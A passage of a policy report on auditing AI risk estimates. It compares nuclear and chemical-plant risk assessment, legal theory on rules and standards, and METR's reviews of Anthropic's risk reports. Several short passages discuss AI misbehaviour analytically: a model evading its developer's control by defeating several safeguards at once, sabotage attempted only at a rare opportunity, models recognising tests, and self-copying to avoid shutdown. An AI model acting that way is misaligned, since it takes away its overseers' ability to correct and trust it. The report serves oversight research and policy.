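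Users of these programs also interpret the instructions differently. The organizers therefore clarified the task and had everyone repeat the calculations, for three rounds in all, which reduced the spread. A single round would have exaggerated how much the programs themselves differed.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the disagreement about AI risk should be as avoidable as the disagreement about the length of a pipe. A company knows how many people can use its model, which filters are switched on and how often those filters stop a known attack. If several teams estimated the risk from the same model, the company could give every team those facts, and an auditor with enough access could confirm them. The teams would also need precise definitions. Otherwise they could count different things as an "attempt" at a cyberattack and disagree, as the plant teams did about a "catastrophic rupture".

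A regulator who sets shared assumptions can make the estimates agree without making them accurate. If the coordinators had told every ASSURANCE team to ignore trucks that move off by accident, the gap between their estimates for the truck's unloading arm would probably have shrunk, but the teams might all have been wrong. Any risk software that a regulator prescribes could have the same effect.

The larger difference is that engineers have more data. They can look up how often pipes break because thousands of similar pipes have been in use for decades. Similar records exist for a few factors in an AI risk estimate, such as the ransoms that criminals collect. Other factors, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic, are more like the three causes of the truck-arm failure that the team had to guess. AI forecasters already disagree widely about these quantities, and the engineering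 exercises give little reason to expect that more careful modelling alone would bring their estimates closer.

Nuclear engineers face a milder version of the problem with new kinds of reactor. Dang and colleagues report that experts consider current PRA methods generally applicable to new designs, but expect to spend more effort identifying what could start an accident and developing data for unfamiliar parts. The experts also saw considerable benefit in doing the assessment early enough to influence the reactor's design. An AI company could likewise use a rough estimate to decide which safeguard to build next, well before the estimate was reliable enough to trigger a legal duty.

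Standard fault trees and event trees also assume that failures don't depend on anyone's strategy. A pump doesn't wear out faster because engineers have published an assessment of it, but an attacker can read about a defence and go around it. Suppose a company's network has ten ways in. Nine each let through one intruder in 1,000, and the tenth lets through half. An intruder who chose at random would succeed about 5% of the time, and one who found the weakest way in would succeed 50% of the time. If the company then fixed that weakness, attackers would look for another, so past success rates would be a poor guide to the next year's. Analysts can model this behaviour, but they would have to estimate how well attackers search and how fast they learn, and two teams could easily disagree about both.

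A model that tries to avoid its developer's control could also be a common cause of failure. It might find a way around several safeguards at once, much as one faulty repair can disable both pumps. Engineers can use past breakdowns to estimate common-cause failures, but AI companies have very few to learn from.

The agreement on ranking is the most encouraging result for AI. If teams agreed that a given model posed a greater risk of cyberattacks than of epidemics, or that one model was more dangerous than another, a regulator could decide what to examine first. But applying a risk threshold requires an absolute number. In the earlier example, a restricted release would add an estimated 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, and the company had promised to stay within 0.2. If other teams' estimates were spread over a factor of 10, centred on 0.1, they would agree more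 closely than the ammonia teams did on ten of their eleven accidents, even with shared assumptions. Yet the estimates would still run from about 0.03 to 0.3 percentage points, so the teams would disagree about whether the release broke the promise.

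## Can outsiders audit a risk estimate without reproducing its number?

Outsiders can audit a risk estimate to a useful extent without reproducing its number. Reviewers who couldn't tell whether an estimate was too high or too low have still found weak inputs, omitted accidents and error ranges that were far too narrow. US nuclear regulation now relies on reviews of this kind, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports in a similar way. But even after a good review, the final figure can be too uncertain for anyone to tell whether it is above or below a limit.

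### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full estimate of the risk from nuclear power plants. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, used event trees and fault trees to analyse two plants. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its executive summary, the study applied the results to 100 reactors and compared them with other hazards. It estimated that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would.

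The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They accepted the basic method, considered the study a substantial advance, and recommended that the NRC use event trees and fault trees more widely. They reported in 1978 that they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were confident that the error ranges were "greatly understated".

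They could judge this from the analysts' methods. Some failure rates came from very little data, and some of the statistics were poor. When the analysts didn't know how closely failures that might share a cause were linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For example, the two pumps described earlier each fail 1% of the time. They fail together once in 10,000 demands if they are independent, and once in 100 if one never fails without the other, so the geometric mean is once in 1,000. A reviewer can see that no evidence supports this midpoint without knowing the true rate.

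The Lewis group also thought the study had dealt inadequately with fires and earthquakes, which could make its estimates too low, and had given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, which could make them too high. The group pointed out that no analysis can list every possible accident, and complained that the study was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. It considered the executive summary a poor description of the study and open to misuse.

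In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The study's account of how accidents happen was therefore still useful, because it had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

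### What a passing peer review certifies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society later wrote a joint standard for PRAs, with roughly 300 detailed requirements for accidents that start with failures inside a plant. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how a plant's owner can use the standard, together with a peer review, to show that its PRA is good enough to support a regulatory decision.

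The reviewers are experienced analysts who did not work on the PRA, and many come from other power companies. They examine the model and its documents, question the people who built it, and decide whether it meets each requirement and at what level of detail. For example, analysts can use industry averages for failure rates at the basic level, but at a higher level they must use the plant's own records for the most important equipment. The plant's analysts must also identify their main assumptions, compare their results with those for similar plants, and explain any large differences. The reviewers record serious shortcomings as "findings", which the owner has to resolve or show to be irrelevant to the decision.

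A plant that passes the review has used accepted methods and documented them well enough for others to follow. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole model and focus on the assumptions that matter for the decision. Passing doesn't show that the estimated accident frequency is correct. Several of the teams that assessed the ammonia store might have passed such a review despite their different answers. But the team with the extreme estimate for the truck's unloading arm would probably have had to defend it during the comparison with similar plants.

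AI risk estimates have no equivalent list of requirements. Each reviewer has to decide what counts as adequate evidence, so two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same report without either making a mistake.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It examined *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which rated the risk of catastrophe from two Claude models acting against human wishes as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR agreed with the overall assessment.

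In March, METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have recognized that Anthropic was testing it, and the company's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR's confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent sabotage, but little evidence against sabotage that the model would attempt only when a rare opportunity arose.

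The May review is the best example of what an audit can find. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, and had cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

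The two most recent reviews, both of the August Risk Report, differed greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

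METR spent eleven weeks studying internal records and interviewing staff for the November review of the section on automated research. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis used a composite of many benchmarks and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

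A test like this, called a sensitivity analysis, shows which assumption the answer depends on, even when nobody knows which version of the assumption is right. Here the answer mattered because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Even with this much access, METR could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it by then.

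The five reviews led Anthropic to revise parts of its reports, but none overturned its overall rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company raised its assessment of risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it found and disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. METR's reviews did not cover those weapons, but an auditor with access to the logs could have checked whether the safeguards were working, without estimating how many people want to make a weapon.

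### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to persuade the regulator, who can reject the case if a single essential step fails. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer might make: its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. Capability evaluations matter most for the first argument.

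The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has much the same structure. Four lesser claims support the earlier one that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" from experience with earlier models and, separately, from its testing of the current ones. It reaches the weaker conclusion of "somewhat unlikely" from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and again from a review of how it trained the current models.

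A reader can accept all four pieces of evidence and still dispute the conclusion. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and each piece cuts the odds to a third. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81 and leave a chance of about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same ability to detect misalignment in a model that behaves well when watched, they may lower the odds little more than one would, leaving a chance of nearly 8%. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A critic can therefore identify the step that needs better evidence, which she couldn't do from the 0.3% figure alone.

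Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. A company's safety case needs a reviewer with the time and motive to look for its faults.

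### Giving each link to a different assessor

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company that calculates risk by multiplying several estimated factors can do this without obviously distorting any of them. With four factors, lowering each by only 44% cuts the result to about a tenth. In its ransomware scenario, SaferAI estimated that there were between 1 and 40 criminal groups, with 10 the most likely number, so no reviewer could call an estimate 44% lower, at 5.6, dishonest.

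A regulator could make this harder by giving each factor to a different assessor. An intelligence agency might estimate the number of attackers, a testing laboratory their chance of success, and a group of insurers the damage. If only one of them wanted to help the company, it would have to cut its own factor by 90% to have the same effect, which other experts would be much more likely to notice. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 successor to the Reactor Safety Study, also gave different questions to different panels of experts. It did this to match each question with the right expertise, but it shows that a regulator can combine such estimates.

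The assessors have to agree on what they are counting. The broad definition of a ransomware attempt gave about 500 a day for each criminal, while SaferAI's definition gave 200 a year. If one assessor counted attempts using the broad definition and another estimated the success rate using SaferAI's, the calculated harm would be about 900 times too high. Because the estimates are multiplied together, caution also compounds: if each of four assessors doubles an estimate to be safe, the result is 16 times too high.

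The number of attempts depends partly on the success rate, so the assessors can't work entirely independently. For a model that evades its developer's control, the links may be impossible to separate.

For rare catastrophes, the worst problem with dividing the work is that it produces no new evidence. An independent panel asked how many biologists would start an epidemic has the same few cases to study as the company's analysts, so it removes the company's bias but leaves most of the uncertainty. Four people who each examine one link in the chain also won't notice a route to catastrophe that the chain omits, so somebody still has to review the whole model, as the Lewis group did.

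### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

A risk model also implies forecasts for the next year or two, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task with AI help or how much criminals will collect in ransoms. Analysts could publish these forecasts, and outsiders could score them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a trial finds the predicted effect, an analyst who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36.

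Analysts get the best expected score on this measure by reporting what they believe. An analyst who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, but a worse score of 0.25 for reporting 10%. Over many forecasts, an analyst who regularly reports lower figures than they believe will do worse than one who doesn't. The regulator should choose the questions, since a company could otherwise pick ones with easy answers.

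Scoring a catastrophe forecast against what happens doesn't work. If the true chance of a major attack is 1.5% a year, the next ten years will probably pass without one. If they do, an analyst who reported 0.15% will score better than one who reported 1.5%. An accurate warning can also score badly because a company that takes it seriously may add safeguards that prevent the event.

Forecasts of nearer events avoid the long wait, but they can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things to happen soon. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions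 that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

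## What does legal theory say about precise rules and open standards as triggers?

A trigger for safety obligations can be a legal rule, which fixes in advance what people must do, or a legal standard, which leaves part of that for someone to judge case by case. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The usual economic argument is that a rule is worth the effort of writing when many similar cases will come up, while a standard works better when cases are rare, varied or quick to change. This favours standards for frontier AI models, which are few and change quickly, but developers can conceal a good deal about their models, which is a reason to prefer rules.

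A limit on the estimated chance of a catastrophe usually works as a standard rather than a rule, even though it contains a number, because it leaves so much to the judgment of the people making the estimate.

### The stock arguments

US Supreme Court justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo disagreed about what a driver should do at an unguarded railway crossing. Holmes wanted a rule that the driver must stop and look. Cardozo preferred a standard of reasonable caution, and described situations in which stopping to look would be unwise. In a passage quoted in Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), Schlag's *Rules and Standards* (1985) uses the dispute to show how predictable such arguments are. Holmes could reply that Cardozo's situations are exceptions, or that drivers can predict how a rule will apply but not what a jury will decide, and Cardozo could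 respond to that as well.

Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, describes the same disagreement in general terms. Supporters of rules call them fairer because everyone on the same side of the line gets the same treatment, while supporters of standards think it is fairer to let a judge consider differences that matter. Each side also claims efficiency, since people can plan around a rule, while a standard doesn't need rewriting whenever circumstances change. Choosing the form of a particular trigger therefore requires working out how much each of these virtues matters in that case.

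A few scholars dispute that rules are always clearer than standards, or that clarity is always a virtue. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, argues that vague standards may serve capitalism and liberalism better than precise rules. If a standard matched what people in a trade already considered fair, they could predict how it would apply more easily than they could with a technical rule they had never read. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, defends some vagueness because it makes people think about what they owe to others.

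Shiffrin's argument has some force for AI companies. An engineer who must decide whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a weapon-maker has to think about weapons, whereas one who only checks whether a score is above 50 does not. But the argument depends on people deliberating in good faith, and a company facing an expensive obligation has a reason to conclude that the help isn't meaningful.

### Hard and soft triggers

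Schlag also divides a legal command into a trigger and a response, and either can be hard or soft. A $10 fine for any sound above 70 decibels is hard in both parts. A court order against "excessive" noise, available only if the harm would be irreparable, is soft in both.

Mixed commands are common in AI safety. Anthropic's old threshold for automated research described in words what a model could do, and crossing it brought demanding duties. A soft trigger with a hard response gives a company an incentive to interpret the trigger narrowly, as Williams and Freund noted. Anthropic's current policy does the reverse for its Risk Reports. They are due on a schedule, so nobody can dispute the trigger, but the company decides how to respond to the findings.

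### What a speed limit gets wrong

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is both, because it forbids driving at 65 on an empty, dry road and permits 55 in thick fog.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use a road, and 100 of them are driving dangerously for the conditions. A speed limit catches 80 safe drivers and misses 40 dangerous ones, for a total of 120 mistakes. A standard of reasonable speed would produce no mistakes if applied perfectly. But if police officers misjudge one driver in ten, they stop 90 safe drivers and miss 10 dangerous ones, for a total of 100 mistakes.

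The two kinds of mistake aren't equally serious. If missing a dangerous driver is five times as bad as stopping a safe one, the rule's mistakes have a weighted total of 280 (80 + 5 × 40) and the standard's have a total of 140 (90 + 5 × 10). The standard is then better, but the rule would be better if officers misjudged more than one driver in five.

A capability threshold of 50 solved hacking tasks out of 100 leads to both kinds of mistake. It covers a harmless model that reached 60 by training on similar puzzles, and misses one that solved 45 but could hack a power station. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch the second model but also cover additional harmless ones. Expert judgement might avoid both mistakes, provided the experts are accurate and want the right answer.

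### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) breaks precision down into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes its author wanted.

Diver compared three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying. One bars pilots after their sixtieth birthday. Another bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some unsafe ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" standard seems to fit the rule's purpose, but people will interpret it very differently. The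 tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they are hard to use.

Only the age limit for airline pilots was a real rule. The US aviation regulator adopted it in 1959, and Congress didn't raise it to 65 until 2007, so a rule can stay in force long after the evidence for it is out of date.

Obvious fixes tend to trade one quality for another. A regulator could exempt "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60, but that brings back the vagueness. It could exempt anyone able to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" also helps little unless the list includes their weights. Many company frameworks likewise list the evidence that decision-makers will consider, but not how much of it would be enough.

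Diver also suggested measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of people to apply the rule to invented cases. The share of answers that matched the rule writer's intention would measure congruence, agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver considered these measures expensive and imperfect.

A regulator could still test how consistently an AI threshold is applied by giving ten auditors the same files on 20 models and asking which ones had crossed a company's biological threshold. If the auditors split evenly on half of the models, the regulator would know before any real dispute that the wording was too loose. The exercise would measure congruence less well, because nobody knows which models are truly dangerous.

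### What precision costs

Ehrlich and Posner (1974) argue in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* that lawmakers should make a law more precise only while the benefits of added detail outweigh the drawbacks. More detail helps people predict how the law applies to them, so fewer break it by mistake and fewer disputes reach court. But lawmakers have to gather information and reach agreement to write the detail, and it will fit some cases badly and go out of date.

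Diver sorted these effects into four groups: how well people comply, how often the rule gives the wrong result, what it costs to write and what it costs to apply. The balance among them varies by subject. Transparent rules are most valuable where people can easily hide harmful conduct, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals. Agencies with many cases to decide also prefer them. Flexible or intricate rules suit subjects where a mistake is very serious, such as the death penalty.

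Large groups of lawmakers tend to choose vague wording because it leaves them less to agree on. That may help explain why sixteen companies could commit in Seoul to setting thresholds without agreeing on what the thresholds would be.

ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, had generally favoured precision. For example, it urged the securities regulator to state certain policies as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". Diver, who had prepared a report for ACUS, thought such general advice was suspect.

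Diver observes that agencies usually write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct. A licensing official has to predict how something large and complicated will turn out, cases are fairly rare, and each matters a great deal to the applicant. Deciding whether a company may release a frontier model has all these features, so Diver's analysis supports using a standard. But it also supports using a transparent rule for conduct that is easy to conceal, and a company can hide a weak test or an unfavourable result.

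The other comparison is between rules for the public and instructions to an agency's own staff. Instructions can be looser because the staff have similar training and work under close supervision. Company safety frameworks began as something like internal instructions, but California's attorney general can now enforce them, and rivals may base their own decisions on them. Wording that colleagues understood well enough may be too vague for these new readers.

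### Before or after people act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a judge or regulator settles much of the content of a standard afterwards. Complexity is a separate matter, since Diver's tables for pilots are a complicated rule and "unreasonable risk" is a simple standard. Kaplow (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore discusses precision and the choice between rules and standards in separate sections.

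The distinction weakens the complaint that rules are crude. Much over- and under-inclusion comes from simplicity, and lawmakers can reduce it by writing a more detailed rule if they have the information and resources to do so. For example, a capability threshold could require success on several kinds of attack, with a defender present, which would fit the danger better than a single total score and still be a rule.

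Kaplow's main argument is that the choice between a rule and a standard should depend on how often the law will be applied. A rule costs more to create, because lawmakers must research the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because companies pay for advice on what it probably means and officials must work out the answer in each case. If a rule costs 10 to write and 0.2 per case, and a standard costs 1 to write and 1.5 per case, the rule is cheaper overall once there are seven or more cases.

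| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 31.0 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 76.0 |

The rule costs 9 more to write and saves 1.3 on each case, so it is cheaper from the seventh case on.

### Few models, many versions

If four companies each release one major new model a year, a regulator has four cases a year. In the first year the standard costs less, at 7 against 10.8 for the rule. If the same rule lasts two years, it covers eight cases and costs less than the standard, at 11.6 against 13. The choice therefore depends on how many cases arise before the rule goes out of date, and AI tests can go out of date quickly. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. A regulator that had to write a new rule every year for four models would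 never recover the cost of writing it.

Each model also comes in several versions, such as a cheaper variant, a later update, or a release with looser safeguards for vetted customers. With five versions of each model, the regulator has 20 cases a year, and the rule costs less than half as much as the standard.

But versions of one model resemble each other, so an official who has judged one can reuse most of the work for the next. If the first version costs 1.5 to judge and each later one costs 0.3, the standard costs 11.8 for all 20, compared with 14 for the rule. As past decisions guide later ones, the standard gradually becomes more like a rule.

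This saving depends on knowing which versions are alike. An update can change a model's score by several points even when the model's name stays the same, and a new scaffold can change it by far more. Someone has to decide when a version needs a fresh judgement, and this narrower question comes up often enough to justify a rule. For example, a regulator could require a new assessment whenever an update raised a model's score on a fixed test by more than 5 points.

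The calculation so far ignores mistakes, which may cost more than the paperwork. Suppose the rule misclassifies one more model in every 20 than the standard, and each mistake costs 40. That adds 2 per case, more than the 1.3 the rule saves, so the standard is cheaper however many cases there are. If the extra mistakes come from the standard instead, because companies apply it to themselves and judge leniently, the rule is cheaper from the third case. Nobody has measured these error rates for AI triggers, so the frequency argument alone isn't enough to choose between a rule and a standard.

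Open standards are also harder to apply before harm occurs. A court can decide what "reasonable speed" meant after a crash, and other drivers learn from the decision. A regulator can't wait for an AI catastrophe to decide what "acceptable risk" meant, so it has to apply the standard before the release, when it knows less than the company does about the model and the cost of further safeguards.

### A number can be a standard

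Under Kaplow's distinction, an AI trigger is a rule to the extent that its content is decided before the assessor starts work, whether or not it contains a number.

| | Content fixed before the assessment (works as a rule) | Content left to the assessor (works as a standard) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Anthropic's mark for two virology planning tasks: a score "above 0.80" | OpenAI's "High" level in biology: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
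| **Risk** | The Dutch limit for new chemical plants, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death at a given spot, when the state prescribes the calculation | The same Dutch limit, when each team chooses its own method and data |

The Dutch limit appears twice with the same wording, and a lawyer would call it a rule. But when teams applied it to the ammonia store using their own methods and data, one team's zone covered about four times as much land as another's.

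A numerical limit on catastrophe risk from AI would leave even more to the assessor's judgement, because the assessor would have to choose the baseline and estimate factors from far less data. Such a limit might be worse than an openly vague standard, because the exact figure would hide how much the result depended on that judgement.

OpenAI's biological threshold is a capability threshold, but two assessors could read the same evidence and disagree about what is "meaningful". Capability triggers are as easy to check as test scores only if the score itself is the trigger, though arguments for them often assume that they always are. Anthropic's mark of 0.80 is precise, but the company treats a pass as one piece of evidence about a threshold written in prose, so the final decision is less precise than the mark.

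Even a score belongs in the left-hand column only if its author has also fixed the tasks, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

Either kind of trigger can therefore become a rule if somebody sets the method in advance. For a capability score, that mostly means writing down a test that someone can run. For a risk estimate, it means choosing official values for quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic, so everyone would get the same estimate but it might be wrong.

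### Requiring companies to plan

When a regulator can't write a reliable rule or a standard it can apply, it can require companies to manage their own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two older ones by the stage at which the law intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation limits the result, such as the amount of pollution. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

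They argue that prescribing methods works best when firms are alike, and limiting results works best when the regulator can measure the results. Management-based regulation is most useful when firms differ and results are hard to measure.

Food safety is one of their examples. An inspector can't see bacteria, and a sausage factory has different hazards from a fish smokery. American rules therefore require a meat plant to identify the steps where contamination could occur and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant then monitors whether it meets the limits, keeps records and acts when a batch fails. The inspector checks the plan and the records. The firm thus turns a broad duty to produce safe food into precise rules for itself.

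Laws that require AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks work in a similar way. The case for them is strong on one of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, since a regulator can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In their terms, a numerical risk threshold is performance-based regulation of a result that nobody can observe. The case is weaker on the other condition, because leading developers build similar models in similar ways. A regulator could therefore prescribe at least some safeguards for all of them, such as minimum protection against theft of a model's weights.

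A firm can also write a plan to satisfy the inspector and then change very little. Coglianese and Lazer recognize this danger and discuss a Massachusetts law that required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. A food company has some reason to take its plan seriously because it loses customers if its food makes them sick, and inspectors can test its meat for salmonella. An AI company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it gains from releasing a model before its rivals do. Its plan therefore needs closer inspection than a food company's, but inspectors have fewer results to check it against.

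### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose an order for introducing the two forms. Lawmakers should start with high-level principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. Regulators should closely supervise how developers meet them and urgently build up their own expertise. As knowledge improves, the requirements should probably become more specific, for example by naming a protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. (Legal Theory Lexicon uses "principle" for a consideration that guides a decision without settling it. Schuett and colleagues' principles are closer to what it calls standards.)

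They explicitly assume that risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If so, a detailed rule written today might lock a poor practice into law and encourage companies to follow its wording rather than reduce risk. Kaplow's argument supports a similar conclusion, because lawmakers who know little about a subject must spend heavily on research to write a good rule, and may soon have to replace it.

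The proposal depends heavily on supervision. Without a capable regulator, the developer decides what "safe" means, and it has the most to gain from a lenient answer. Schuett and colleagues recognize this, so they want regulators to build capacity urgently. But a government could easily pass the principle and postpone hiring the experts. Until they arrive, a crude rule that an ordinary official can apply may control companies better than a principle that only a specialist can apply.

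The order also depends on having time to move from principles to rules. The pilots' age limit took 48 years to change, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. If the most dangerous models arrive before regulators have learned enough to write rules, regulators will have to govern those models with principles. Lawmakers could set a date by which the regulator must replace each principle with a rule or explain publicly why it can't, though the regulator might write a bad rule to meet the deadline.

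Principles are least useful to a rival laboratory deciding whether to match a competitor's restraint. It can't tell from outside whether the competitor's safeguards are "adequate", and the competitor may sincerely mean something different by the word. A regulator could help by publishing its reasons whenever it applied a principle, so that early decisions guided later ones, as court judgments do. But those reasons would often depend on confidential test results and safeguards, and a redacted decision would give a rival little guidance.

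## What happens when the regulator owns the risk model?

If a regulator writes the risk model and sets its main parameters, a company can no longer lower its risk estimate by choosing convenient assumptions, and analysts who start from the same facts get much the same answer. Regulators already do this, at least in part, for American reactors, Dutch chemical sites and large banks. Disputes continued in all three industries, but many were now about the regulator's parameters instead of the company's calculation. If a regulator did the same for AI, auditors could agree on whether an AI model had crossed a risk threshold, but their answer might still depend on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack.

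### The NRC's colour bands

The NRC has its own risk model of every commercial reactor in the United States. It says these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models grew from two sets of simplified event trees in the early 1980s into full probabilistic risk assessments. The models calculate how equipment failures and operators' responses could lead to core damage.

The NRC uses them when its inspectors find that a plant's owner has done something wrong, such as neglecting a pump. Inspectors first screen out minor problems, which they label green, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020). For each remaining problem, analysts calculate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase below one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. A worse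 colour brings more inspections, so the colour system is a working example of risk thresholds.

Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is higher by 5 in 100,000 whenever a certain pump is broken. If the pump was broken for 30 days, the increase is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 30/365, or about 4 in a million, which is rated white. If it was broken for only seven days, the increase is just under one in a million, which is rated green. When the failure date is unknown, analysts usually count half the time since the pump last passed a test. If it passed 60 days ago, they would count 30 days, so the owner has good reason to look for evidence that it failed only a week ago.

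The NRC fixes the model and the bands, and the owner supplies the plant's design and its maintenance and test records. The NRC's *SPAR Model Reviews* describes how reviewers use checklists to confirm that each model represents the plant as built and operated. The owner can challenge a preliminary colour at a meeting with the NRC, and often uses its own PRA to do so.

A finding can be serious even if no harm resulted. In one letter to a plant's owner, the NRC described a loss of cooling during a shutdown. The operators restored cooling well before the water boiled, but the NRC's preliminary finding was still worse than green. The loss had occurred early in the shutdown, when no automatic system was available to inject water and the main containment was not functional.

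The approach failed at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, partly because it estimated that the added risk was small. In early 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The risk estimate covered cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid but not corrosion of the lid. The NRC also took until May 2003 to finalize its red finding. Owning the model did not help the NRC foresee an accident that the analysis left out, or decide a complicated case quickly.

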